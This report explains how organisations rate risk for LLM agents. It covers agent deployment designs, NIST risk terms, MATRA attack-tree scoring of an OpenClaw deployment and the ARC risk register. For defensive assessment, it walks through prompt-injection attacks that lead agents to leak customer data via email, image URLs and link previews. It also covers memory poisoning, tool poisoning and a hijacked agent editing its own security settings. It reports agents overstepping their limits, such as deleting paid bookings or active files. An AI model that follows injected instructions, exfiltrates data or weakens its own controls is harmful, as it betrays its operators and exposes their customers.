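# Risk ratings and residual risk for LLM agents across deployment designs

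## Agent designs, failure modes and the terms of risk assessment

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. Organisations use agents to answer mail, write software, operate websites and update business records. A person can usually check a chatbot's answer before relying on it, but an agent with access to a bank account may make a payment based on the same error. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that such actions can be difficult to reverse.

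An organisation that deploys an agent has to judge how likely each kind of failure is, how much harm it would do, and how much risk remains after protective measures. These judgements depend heavily on the deployment design, meaning the agent's tools, data, identity, memory, isolation, human approvals and links to other agents.

### The agent loop

An online shop might use an assistant to answer customer email. The assistant has one tool that queries the customer database and another that sends mail, and it keeps notes from one day to the next. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the model receives the email and the shop's standing instructions, then produces a structured request containing the name of the database tool and the order number to look up. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests the next action, a reply to the customer,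 and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the same cycle of observing, proposing, executing and appending the result. The paper says this cycle matters for security because the sequence of tool calls emerges while the agent runs, rather than being fixed in advance by a programmer, and depends on text that includes documents, tool outputs and messages written by outsiders. Syed and colleagues also include in their definition of an agent that people check its work far less often than it acts.

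The model also cannot reliably tell who wrote which text, because the software joins the shop's instructions, the customer's email and the database result into a single sequence before the model processes it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) attributes most of the problem to models following instructions that appear in content, whether or not they came from the operator. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this behavior.

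### Deployment designs

Researchers sort agents in several ways. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes web, coding and computer-use agents by the environment they work in. Syed and colleagues use five classes based mainly on who controls whom, and *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has seven categories. For a risk assessment, it is more useful to know what the agent reads, what it can change, whose identity it uses and when a person has to approve its actions. The table gives typical arrangements for six common designs, though individual products differ.

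| Design | What it reads | What it can change | Whose identity it uses | When a human approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | The user's question and a fixed set of documents | Nothing; it returns text | None, or an account with few rights | The user reads the answer before acting on it |
| Retrieval assistant inside office software | Mail, files, calendars and chats that the user can open | Drafts; in some products also files and sent mail | The signed-in user's | Usually before a message goes to other people |
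| Coding agent | Source code, documentation, packages, command output, web pages | Files, and anything its commands can reach | The developer's, plus any keys on the machine | Before each risky command, or only when an automatic check raises an alarm |
| Browser or computer-use agent | Everything on the screen, including strangers' web pages | Whatever a click or keystroke can change | The user's logged-in sessions | Before purchases, messages or logins, if the product asks |
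| Workflow agent with standing credentials | Incoming mail, tickets, forms and database records | Records, payments and outgoing messages | A service account that is always active | For exceptional cases, or never |
| Multi-agent system | Any of the above, plus messages from other agents | The combined reach of its members | Several identities, linked by delegation | Often only at the start of the task |

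The shop's assistant is a workflow agent. If it could only draft replies for an employee to send, it would be much closer to the retrieval assistant, even with the same model and database.

An agent often reads more than its task requires. *AC4A* (2026) points out that a browser agent checking a calendar gets the whole page, including every other entry and any personal details. In a multi-agent system, a lead agent, the orchestrator, splits the task among sub-agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) notes that each sub-agent may hold its own credentials and call its own tools. A summary of a customer's email could then reach an agent that never opens the mailbox.

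The evidence for human approval as a control is poor. In August 2026 Willison reported a controlled test that Anthropic published when it made automatic approval the default in most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, one permission request was replaced by a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic put the automatic mode's refusal rate at 89%. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but the human figure alone is a reason not to treat an approval button as a strong control. Approval rules can also fail to cover risky actions. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval, and Willison described how images in those messages triggered requests to outside servers, which could leak data.

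Kim and colleagues give a finer classification, with seven dimensions that each run from least to most flexible. The dimensions are the trust an agent places in its inputs, the sensitivity of the data it can access, its workflow, actions, memory, tools and user interface. The shop's assistant is at the flexible end for inputs (anyone can write to it), workflow, actions and memory, in the middle for data and tools, and at the rigid end for its text-only interface. Kim and colleagues hold that more flexibility generally means more ways to attack. This ordering is plausible and draws on a review of 128 papers, but it has no unit, so the shop cannot use it to work out how much risk it would remove by deleting the assistant's notes every evening.

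### Five failure modes

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as an email to the shop. An attacker could write in about a late parcel and add a line telling the assistant to include the last fifty customers' addresses in its reply. If the model complies, the attacker gets the addresses without breaking into a computer.

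Identity abuse is the use of an agent's credentials or delegated authority for actions that nobody authorised. For example, an assistant queries a customer database through a service account that can open every record. A man gives the assistant his former wife's order number and asks for her new delivery address. He has no right to see it, but the assistant gives it to him because its own account has access. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* lists it alongside stolen access tokens, agents that escalate their privileges after prompt injection, and compromised sub-agents.

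A supply-chain compromise works through a component the agent depends on, such as a model, package, plugin, skill or tool server. Suppose the shop connects its assistant to the database with a free plugin, and the plugin's new maintainer releases an update that copies each query result to an outside server. The attack need not involve code. Kim and colleagues describe tool poisoning, in which the attacker puts instructions into a tool's name or description, and the model reads them when it decides which tool to call.

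An agent has excessive agency when it has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. This can cause harm even without an attacker. Suppose a shop's assistant only needs to look up orders, but its database account can also delete them. If a customer asks it to "get rid of my old orders", it might erase records that the accounts department needs. Syed and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old". Excess permissions also increase the damage that a hijacked agent can do.

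Memory poisoning plants false or malicious content in an agent's stored memory so that it affects later sessions. For example, an attacker emails the shop's assistant and tells it to note that a supplier has changed its bank account. Weeks later, an employee asks for the account number and the assistant gives the false one. Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning under attacks by adversaries with access to the agent's internal components, which they regard as severe but less practical. For the shop, that would understate the likelihood, because anyone who can write to an agent that makes its own notes from what it reads has a route into its memory. Later experiments test how well this works.

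Four of these failure modes have close counterparts in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), a list of agent risks from OWASP, a community project on software security. The counterparts are Agent Goal Hijack, Identity & Privilege Abuse, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, and Memory & Context Poisoning. The document has no separate entry for excessive agency but mentions it as a subject the project had already covered.

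In practice, these failures combine. For example, an email on Monday leads the assistant to save a note that messages from a certain domain come from the shop's auditors, who are allowed to see full customer lists. On Thursday, someone sends a short, polite request for the list from that domain. The request contains no suspicious instruction, so an injection filter has little to detect. The assistant retrieves its note, queries the database through the service account and sends the list. Prompt injection, memory poisoning and identity abuse each contribute a step, and the account's excessive permissions determine how many customers' data is exposed. Assessors who rate the four separately in a risk register could rate each as minor. Attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes to a harmful outcome, are one way to rate the whole sequence.

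### The lethal trifecta and blast radius

Willison's lethal trifecta is a quick test for one risk, data theft. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. Even a tool that loads images or opens web addresses can meet the third condition, because the address itself can carry data.

The shop's assistant has all three conditions by design. Restricting each database query to the sender's own orders would help a good deal, because an attacker could then extract only their own data. It would not help to restrict replies to the original sender, since that is the attacker. Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions, and he usually recommends removing the outward channel. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does this by limiting outbound network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that the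 mode does not stop an injection from reaching the model or distorting an answer. An agent without the trifecta can still delete orders or give a customer false information.

Blast radius is everything that a compromised agent can reach or damage, so it covers these other harms as well. For coding agents, Willison advises that any cloud credentials the agent can read belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. *Delegation Without Trust* requires that an agent be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker controls every word the model produces. This standard is demanding, but an engineer can check it by examining permissions, without estimating how often attacks on the model will succeed.

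### Likelihood, impact and residual risk

This report's risk vocabulary follows the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Risk depends on how much harm an event would cause and how likely the event is. Impact is the magnitude of that harm, whether to the organisation, individuals or others.

NIST divides likelihood into the chance that someone initiates the event and the chance that the event, once initiated, does harm. For the shop, these are the chance that anyone sends a malicious email and the chance that the email works. The distinction matters for nearly all the experimental evidence on agents, because an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal, is evidence only about the second part. The first part depends on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of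 target, which laboratory tests of a model cannot measure.

A control is a measure that lowers likelihood or impact, and residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied. Inherent risk is risk rated before controls are counted. The 2012 guide has no glossary entry for inherent risk, but NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) defines it as the risk to an entity if management takes no direct or focused action to alter its severity. That definition comes from COSO, which publishes a widely used framework for business risk. The NIST publication also distinguishes target residual risk, the amount an organisation is willing to bear, from actual residual risk, the amount it has.

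Inherent risk, meaning risk before controls, is awkward to rate for agents because developers train many models to resist injected instructions, and that training can be counted either as a control or as part of the product. If a shop counts it as a control, the inherent risk of its assistant is very high and the reduction to residual risk looks large. If the shop counts it as part of the product, the inherent risk and the reduction are both smaller, but the actual danger is the same. A claimed reduction in risk therefore means little unless the assessor lists which controls the inherent rating left out.

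### Ratings and probabilities

Most organisations rate likelihood and impact on ordinal scales such as low, moderate and high. These scales rank risks without showing how far apart they are. Probabilities are numerical, so an assessor can say that a 20% risk is twice as likely as a 10% risk, and can multiply either probability by a sum of money.

NIST's sample scales define ratings loosely. "Moderate" covers scores from 21 to 79 out of 100, and according to the 2012 guide, even the likelihood score is based on evidence, experience and judgement rather than being a statistical likelihood. The scale also gives frequencies for accidents, with moderate meaning between one and ten times a year, but it gives only phrases such as "somewhat likely" for attacks. The shop could therefore rate both accidental deletion and prompt injection as moderate, even though only the deletion rating would correspond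 to a yearly frequency and the other would be an impression.

The rule for combining ratings can also change the result, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose the shop rates the likelihood that someone will send a malicious email as very high, the likelihood that the email will work as low, and the impact of a customer data leak as high. NIST's sample tables combine the two likelihoods into a moderate overall likelihood, which together with the high impact gives a moderate risk. NIST also permits an organisation to use the higher of the two likelihoods, which gives a high risk in the same tables, or the lower, which gives a low risk.

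NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) works through a numerical alternative for a health database. The assessors put the chance that a known group will target the database at 70% and the chance that the attack succeeds at 30%, which gives a 21% chance of a breach. A breach would cost between $1.3 million and $2.5 million, so the exposure is $273,000 to $525,000. If a new control cut the chance of success to 10%, the residual exposure would be $91,000 to $175,000, and the organisation could compare the saving with the control's price, which it could not do with ratings such as "high" and "moderate".

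*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues on these grounds for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges and probability distributions. NIST also prefers quantitative methods in its 2025 guidance, but accepts that they are not always possible. The objection to quantitative methods is that numbers can conceal guesswork. In the health example, the 30% came from internal tests and network scans, but the 70% was a belief about criminals' intentions, so the product of the two is no more reliable than the 70%.

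Either kind of estimate needs a stated attacker, configuration and time horizon. In one of the strongest test results of 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 indirect injection scenarios on coding agents, and Willison relays that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode. The result holds only for those scenarios and the software versions available on 17 July 2026. Willison proposed a different route, a malicious package disguised as a routine step in running a project's tests, and could not see how automatic mode would stop it. Attackers also adjust to defences, which NIST calls threat shifting. Even if the attempts had been independent, zero successes in 720 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 0.4%.

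Whether 0.4% is small depends on the time horizon. If each malicious email to the shop had a 0.4% chance of working, independently of the others, ten such emails in a year would give the attackers about a 4% chance of at least one success, and five hundred would give them about an 87% chance.

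## Expert ratings with attack trees

Few organisations can run 720 test attacks on their own agent. More often, someone who knows the system studies its design, works out how an attacker could reach what needs protecting, and rates each route by judgement. MATRA, a method that Van hamme and colleagues published in May 2026, applies this approach to LLM agents. They rate one deployment before and after controls and print their lookup tables, so a reader can repeat the calculations.

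The deployment uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram.

### Attack trees

MATRA derives its likelihoods from attack trees. Schneier (1999) explained the technique in *Attack Trees* using the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, an open safe, is at the top of the tree. Below it are alternative ways to open the safe, such as picking the lock, cutting through the door or learning the combination. Any one of them is enough, so they form an OR node. Eavesdropping on the combination requires both that the attacker is listening and that the owner says the combination aloud, so these two conditions form an AND node.

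The analyst gives each of the lowest steps a value, and fixed rules determine the values of the nodes above. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node takes the sum of its branches. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the safe's combination. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper. A control on the cheapest route can therefore raise the attacker's cost by no more than the difference between that route and the next cheapest.

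By the same reasoning, Schneier concluded that doubling the key length of the email encryption program PGP would hardly matter, since an attacker could record the victim's keystrokes instead. Schneier concedes that the analyst may forget an attack, and suggests having other people add to the tree, over several months if necessary.

### MATRA's four stages

The assessor first describes the system and lists its assets. In the invented OpenClaw example, which follows the product's documented features, a lone developer runs an online booking platform. The agent takes orders over Telegram, answers customers' support email, browses the web, runs shell commands and keeps a long-term memory. It can query the production database, which also serves the website, the payment system and the reporting dashboard. A file in its workspace contains database credentials and API keys. The agent runs without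 a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what executed code can reach) because OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* page lists sandboxing as off by default. The agent combines the coding, browser and workflow designs, and it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Van hamme and colleagues count seven assets, including the platform's customers, whom a hijacked agent could phish from an address they trust.

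The assessor next rates how much harm would follow if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This produces nine impact scenarios, eight of them rated High. The assessor also identifies the possible sources of each scenario. Van hamme and colleagues choose a malicious customer with low capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider with capability between the two, and accidents. They consider the malicious customer the most realistic attacker, since anyone can write to a support address. They drop any pairing of source and scenario that lacks a credible motive or a way in.

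Poisoned long-term memory is the only scenario with an impact rating as low as Moderate. That rating is questionable, because a false memory can steer the agent towards one of the other eight outcomes. An assessor who accepts the rating needs to add memory as an injection route in the other trees, or the analysis will omit the combined attack.

In the third stage, the assessor builds a tree for each scenario, starting with two objectives that must both succeed. In an attack, the first objective is to manipulate the model, and the second depends on the attacker's goal. To steal data, the attacker must then get the data out. To corrupt records, the attacker must make the model carry out an unauthorised action, and to cause an outage, that action must consume excessive resources. For accidents, a model error replaces manipulation. Each objective divides into techniques, and the techniques into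 concrete routes such as "an instruction in a support email". The fourth stage scores the tree, first as the system stands and then with controls added.

### From ratings to a score

Two ratings determine the likelihood of each route. Capability fit compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the route demands. It is High if the attacker is skilled enough, Moderate if the attacker falls one level short and Low if two levels short. Residual success likelihood is the assessor's judgement of how likely the route is to work with the current controls in place. A lookup table combines them:

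| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Each objective takes the rating of its highest-rated route, since an attacker needs only one. The scenario takes the rating of its lowest-rated objective (the weakest-link view of the attack), since the attack fails if either objective fails. These rules extend the simplest version of Schneier's attack tree, in which an OR node is possible if any of its branches is possible and an AND node is possible only if all of them are.

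Finally, the assessor converts Low, Moderate and High to 1, 2 and 3 and multiplies likelihood by impact. The possible scores are 1 (Very Low), 2 (Low), 3 and 4 (both Moderate), 6 (High) and 9 (Very High).

### Stealing the customer database

Suppose a competitor sends the developer's support address an email containing hidden instructions. The agent reads it, queries the database and sends the customer records to the competitor. A competitor with moderate capability has a High fit with any route that requires low or moderate skill. Without controls, residual success is also High, both for the injection and for the ways of getting the data out. Both objectives are therefore rated High, so the lower of the two ratings is High. With High impact, the score is 3 × 3 = 9.

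The developer now turns on a sandbox without network access, so a shell command can no longer upload the records to an outside server. The agent can still email them, because the gateway, the process that connects the agent to its messaging channels, sends the email from outside the sandbox. The agent can also put customer records into the web address of an image in its Telegram reply, and Telegram loads the image automatically. Like the longer PGP key, the sandbox closes one route and leaves easier ones open. Two routes are still rated High, so the objective is High and the score is still 9.

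The score falls to 3 only when the developer adds a list of permitted email recipients and sanitises the agent's output so that links and images cannot carry data out. Getting data out is then rated Low, which gives a score of 1 × 3 = 3. Injection is still rated High, so the agent is as easy to hijack as before. This agrees with Willison's advice to remove the outward channel rather than rely on the model to resist injection.

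Whether 3 is the right score depends on details the rating omits. Part of the agent's job is to answer customers, so its recipient list presumably includes them. Such a list would stop the competitor but not a malicious customer, who could ask for the records and receive them at a permitted address. Excluding customers from the list would prevent the agent from doing its support work, so the database query itself would have to be limited to the sender's own bookings.

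The rating for links is another weak point. Van hamme and colleagues distinguish images, which Telegram loads automatically, from ordinary links, which they rate Moderate because they assume the user must click. But Telegram also previews ordinary links, which sends a request to the linked address. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw leaked data this way, with no click, under its default Telegram settings. PromptArmor sells AI security services, but it describes the mechanism clearly and gives the setting that turns previews off. The default score does not change, because the image route was already High. But a developer who trusted the Moderate rating for links and sanitised only images would leave a High route open.

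In the deployment that Van hamme and colleagues describe, the browser runs outside the sandbox, and a hijacked agent could also leak customer records by using it to open an attacker's web address with the records appended. Neither a recipient list nor cleaning the text of replies would prevent this. OpenClaw offers a sandboxed browser, but that browser has its own network because it needs network access to be useful.

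Even "sandboxed" needs a definition. In OpenClaw's minimal example configuration, group chats run in a container while the owner's main chat runs on the host machine. An "elevated" mode also lets commands run outside the container. A container with no network access could not query a database over the network, so a working deployment needs to allow that connection.

### Overloading and corrupting the database

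In the outage scenario, the developer asks the agent to research a web page where a competitor has planted an instruction to run a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, that makes ten billion pairs. The database runs out of capacity, and customers cannot book or pay. Manipulation and resource consumption are both High, so the default score is 9. Van hamme and colleagues reduce it to 3 by limiting how long a query may run, rejecting queries with a high estimated cost and capping the number of connections.

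The corruption scenario needs no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid command but omits the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels every old booking, including paid ones. Customers receive false notices and the payment system attempts refunds. This is excessive agency, and similar destructive errors have occurred in real deployments. Van hamme and colleagues rate the chance of the model error as Moderate and know of no control that lowers it. They rate the chance of the harmful action as High, because the agent writes to the database without asking anyone. The lower of the two ratings, Moderate, gives a score of 2 × 3 = 6. If the agent's database account is read-only, the chance of the action falls to Low and the score to 3.

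Sandboxing helps in neither case, since the agent has to reach the database to do its job.

Both scenarios end with a rating of 3, but their controls differ considerably in strength. PostgreSQL, the database in the example, lets an ordinary session change its own time limit, so a hijacked agent that writes raw commands could turn the limit off. Similarly, the cost check works only if separate software enforces it. Missing write permissions are harder to get around because the database rejects the command. But a read-only account also prevents the agent from doing its task, which was to cancel the unpaid bookings. The workspace still contains a file of production database credentials. If the agent can read them and they allow writing, the read-only account protects much less than its rating implies.

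Van hamme and colleagues also suggest a review step, in which the database holds the change until a person confirms it. This would keep the function but depend on human approval, which has a poor record. Still, a reviewer who sees "4,000 bookings affected" has better evidence than one who sees only a command.

### Recomputing the published scores

The printed tables do not fully reproduce the printed scores. In the outage scenario the competitor has moderate capability, so the capability fit is High unless a heavy query demands high skill. With query limits in place, residual success is Low, and the lookup table gives Moderate for High fit and Low residual success. The risk would be 2 × 3 = 6, but Van hamme and colleagues report Low and a risk of 3. Their figure follows from the table only if every heavy-query route demands high skill, which is hard to believe when a heavy query can be a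 one-line command. The customer-data case has the same problem whenever the attacker is skilled enough to use a remaining way to get the data out.

In the accident scenario there is no attacker, so the inherent chance of the error replaces capability fit and caps the result. The lookup table would turn a Moderate inherent chance and High residual success into High, but the cap keeps the likelihood at Moderate. This rule gives the reported likelihoods, but the impact ratings are inconsistent. Accidental damage to the database's integrity is Moderate in the impact table and High in the risk table. With Moderate impact, the scores would be 4 and 2.

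| Case | Reported score | Score from the printed tables |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data, sandbox only | 9, then 9 | 9, then 9 |
| Customer data, recipient list and output sanitisation | 9, then 3 | 9, then 6 if the attacker has enough skill |
| Heavy queries, query limits | 9, then 3 | 9, then 6 if the attacker has enough skill |
| Mistaken update, read-only account | 6, then 3 | 6, then 3 with High impact; 4, then 2 with Moderate impact |

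A plausible explanation is that Van hamme and colleagues applied the ceiling to attackers too. Taking the lower of the two ratings everywhere would produce all the reported likelihoods, and that rule would be easier to defend. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* objects that NIST's table for combining likelihoods can rate a successful attack as more likely than an attack, which is impossible. In its example, a Moderate chance of attack and a Very High chance of success give a High chance of loss. The FAIR Institute promotes a competing method, but its logic is sound. MATRA's table likewise combines Moderate capability fit and High residual success into a High rating. A defender could reply that capability fit is not a probability, but then it would be unclear what the combined rating is a likelihood of.

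The discrepancy changes the final label but not the comparison between controls. A sandbox alone still does nothing against data theft, and closing the other ways out still helps. However, a score of 3 is Moderate and 6 is High, so an organisation that accepts Moderate risks but not High ones would approve the deployment at 3 and refuse it at 6.

### What a fall from 9 to 3 means

A scenario with High impact can only score 3, 6 or 9. No control on likelihood, however good, can bring the score below 3, because the scale, unlike Schneier's simplest trees, has no level for "impossible". Eight of the nine OpenClaw scenarios have this floor. To get below it, the developer has to reduce the impact, for instance by giving the agent a copy of the database without names and addresses. The floor is a reasonable warning that a rare disaster still deserves attention, but it also gives an adequate control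 and an excellent one the same score.

The numbers also cannot show that risk has fallen to a third. They are labels for ranks, and as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* points out, multiplication has no defined meaning for ranks. Suppose Low, Moderate and High each covered a third of a scale from 0 to 100. A control that cut the chance of data theft from 70% to 30% would reduce the risk to a little under half and take the score from 9 to 3. A control that cut the chance from 90% to 0.9% would reduce the risk to a hundredth, but the score would still go from 9 to 3.

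Scores can even rank risks in the wrong order. On the same scale of thirds, a 1% chance of a loss of 90 has an expected loss of 0.9 and scores 3, while a 50% chance of a loss of 30 has an expected loss of 15 and scores 2. The same paper reproduces a matrix from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, the only three-by-three matrix with three outcome levels that avoids certain inconsistencies of this kind when the scales are linear. It rates every low-likelihood combination as Low, even when the impact is high, whereas MATRA rates low likelihood with high impact as Moderate. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) also noted that little rigorous research had checked whether risk matrices improve decisions.

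The rules for passing ratings up the tree understate risk in some cases and overstate it in others. Counting only the highest-rated route ignores the number of routes. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, an attacker who tries them all has a 41% chance of success, but the rule records the rating for 10%. Closing four of the routes would not change the score. Counting only the lowest-rated objective tends to overstate the risk, since two independent steps that each have a 50% chance of working will both work only 25% of the time.

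Steps in an attack are seldom independent, though, and taking the minimum can then be more seriously misleading. The score is too high if the easiest injection and the easiest way out are never available in the same session. It can also be too low, because a hijacked agent may first weaken the controls. Van hamme and colleagues list this as a separate scenario, in which an attacker changes the agent's security settings. For example, the Telegram preview setting that PromptArmor recommends is a line in a file in the owner's home directory, and without a sandbox the agent's own tools may be able to edit that file. A sandbox would prevent this, so it could keep another control working even though it gets no credit in the customer-data score. An assessor who scores one scenario at a time cannot see that effect.

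The score does not reflect how often attacks occur, which NIST counts as part of likelihood. In MATRA, the assessor uses motive and access to decide whether to include a threat source, and the later ratings concern only whether an attack would work. A booking platform that receives one malicious email a year gets the same score of 9 as one that receives five hundred. The ratings also do not cover a specified period, so an organisation cannot convert them into an expected number of incidents or an annual loss.

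The likelihoods in the OpenClaw ratings are all expert opinion, not the results of tests on this deployment. Controlled experiments have measured attack success rates for defended agents, which an assessor could use to inform a residual rating. The ratings also cover only a single-agent design, though some of the analysis carries over to simpler designs. Van hamme and colleagues observe that in a read-only assistant, an attack on integrity can change only the text that the user receives. A multi-agent system would add several sets of credentials and new injection routes through messages between agents, and the example does not rate these.

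Van hamme and colleagues defend the coarse scales, stress that others can audit the ratings, and supplement the weakest-link score with a view of the full attack surface. The case for auditing is the strongest. Each rating belongs to a named route, so a critic can dispute whether a link really requires a click without rejecting the rest, and the mismatch in the tables came to light only because the paper included them. Coarse scales avoid false precision, but they make the boundaries between levels matter more, as the gap between 3 and 6 illustrates. The view of the full attack surface addresses the objection about counting routes. It still shows the High rating for injection after the score has fallen, which matters because one new outward channel, such as a second messaging app with link previews, would return the customer-data risk to 9.

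### OpenClaw's own ratings

The OpenClaw project has also rated its own software. Its community-maintained draft, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, scores threats by likelihood and impact, with impact rated up to Critical. Direct prompt injection and publishing malicious skills (downloadable extensions) are both rated High for likelihood and Critical for impact. Indirect injection is rated High for both.

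None of the four threat sources in the MATRA example attacks through a component that the developer installs, such as a skill, although the email connection is itself a community extension. The project treats this attack route as one of its most serious, acknowledges that no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges, and has already had malicious skills on its marketplace. Schneier warned about forgetting attacks, and a second team's list made this omission easy to spot.

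The project's document doesn't explain how it combines likelihood and impact into an overall risk rating. Credential theft and execution of an attacker's commands both have Medium likelihood and Critical impact, but the overall risk is Critical for the theft and High for the commands. High likelihood with Medium impact also leads to High in one row and Medium in another, so the overall rating must depend on something else. An earlier version, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework*, included a residual rating for individual threats. For example, it rated impersonation of a permitted sender, a form of identity abuse, as a Medium residual risk, with the more informative explanation that some messaging channels remained open to spoofing.

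The project describes one attack that resembles the customer-data case, in which a poisoned web page hijacks the agent and the agent sends data out. It rates the two steps High and Medium. With High impact, the attack would score 6 under MATRA's rules, while Van hamme and colleagues give data theft a 9. The two assessments may disagree less than these scores suggest, because the project is rating web requests, while the 9 also reflects email and images. They may also start from different setups. A diagram in the threat model labels the Docker sandbox as the default, but according to OpenClaw's sandboxing page, sandboxing is off until the owner enables it. The label may only mean the default type of sandbox, but an assessor who took it to mean that sandboxing is on by default would start from a safer system than most owners have.

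NIST defines reproducibility as the ability of different experts to produce the same results from the same data. Testing it would require separate teams to rate the same deployment, with the same settings, attackers and scales. The two OpenClaw assessments share none of these exactly, so their differences cannot be used to measure how much ratings vary between experts.

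## Risk registers and severity scores

An attack tree covers one deployment, and drawing one takes an expert's time. An organisation with dozens of agents needs a form that developers can fill in and a central team can compare across projects. A risk register gives every project the same list of risks to rate. A severity score uses a fixed formula to turn facts about a weakness into a number.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes a risk register for agents called the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. It comes from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The main attempt at a severity score for agents is OWASP's extension of the standard score for software flaws.

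### From capabilities to controls

An assessor using ARC starts by listing what the agent can do without a person's help. Khoo and colleagues define 13 capabilities, such as searching the internet, making payments and running code. They list capabilities rather than tools because several search products do the same job, and a single tool server for GitHub allows many different actions. Rules for each tool would also go out of date quickly.

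Each capability brings its own risks. Internet access, for example, exposes an agent to prompt injection through malicious websites and to reliance on unreliable pages. Every agent also has 18 baseline risks from its components and design, including poisoned memory and over-broad permissions. Each entry in the register needs a source, a failure mode (agent error, outside manipulation or a faulty tool) and a resulting harm. The draft register has 46 risks.

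Each risk maps to technical controls at three levels. Level 0 controls, such as using only models from trusted developers, are compulsory. Teams should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, such as human approval before high-impact actions. Level 2 controls, such as reading a model's safety documentation, are recommended for high-risk systems.

The assessor scores each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, and the organisation sets a minimum for each score, called the relevance threshold. Only risks that reach both minimums need explicit mitigation.

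### Researcher and Vibe Coder

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical agents, Researcher and Vibe Coder. Researcher takes a question, searches the web and writes a report. Vibe Coder builds web apps from plain-language descriptions, runs them and deploys them to a staging environment, where people test software before release. The table gives ratings for the failure modes covered here.

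| Agent | Risk | Failure mode | Impact | Likelihood | Reason for the rating | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Injection through websites | Prompt injection | 4 | 5 | Real cases exist, and the attacker needs no access | Yes |
| Researcher | Poisoned memory | Memory poisoning | 3 | 1 | Only the system owner can update the memory | No |
| Researcher | Tool poisoning | Supply-chain compromise | 2 | 1 | Trusted search tools; each request runs in its own container | No |
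| Researcher | Privilege escalation | Identity abuse | 1 | 1 | No restricted resources to reach | No |
| Researcher | Over-broad permissions | Excessive agency | 1 | 1 | No restricted resources to reach | No |
| Vibe Coder | Deletion of files or database tables | Excessive agency | 3 | 4 | Other coding agents have done it, but this one works only in staging | Yes |

These ratings make sense given the designs. Researcher has no internal data, so extra permissions would give an attacker very little. If the company connected Researcher to its own files, the developers would have to declare a new capability, which would add four risks. The two ratings of 1 would then no longer hold.

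Khoo and colleagues report 38 applicable risks for Researcher, 10 of them relevant, and 48 for Vibe Coder, 25 of them relevant. The relevant counts are not a direct comparison of how risky the two systems are, because their companies set different thresholds. Researcher's company uses 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, while Vibe Coder's uses 3 for both. A risk rated 3 for both impact and likelihood would therefore count as relevant for Vibe Coder but not for Researcher.

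None of Researcher's published ratings combines a likelihood of exactly 3 with an impact of 3 or more, so applying Vibe Coder's lower threshold would add no risks to Researcher's list. Applying Researcher's stricter threshold might remove some of Vibe Coder's 25 risks, but readers cannot check this because Khoo and colleagues publish only one of Vibe Coder's ratings.

The published totals do not match the printed register, which lists only 46 risks although one total is 48. Applying each agent's capabilities to the printed list gives 28 risks for Researcher, 9 of which are relevant under the printed ratings, and 37 for Vibe Coder. The main text cites risk numbers as high as 54, so the published totals probably come from an earlier, longer register. Vibe Coder has about ten more risks than Researcher by either count.

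Even correct totals would depend on how finely the register divides each subject. Four of Researcher's nine relevant risks concern the text it writes, such as false statements and controversial content. Website injection counts as one risk, as does controversial content. The number of relevant risks is a fair guide to how much compliance work a team faces, but a poor guide to expected harm.

### How the register treats likelihood and residual risk

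ARC's likelihood scale runs from very rare to very likely, but the reasons given for the scores are mostly about whether anyone has demonstrated the problem. Website injection gets a 5 because there are several real cases. Leaking personal information gets a 3 because researchers have shown it in language models but not in web search agents. File deletion gets a 4 even though Khoo and colleagues call such failures relatively rare. Like MATRA's ratings, these scores have no stated time period and don't account for how often attackers try.

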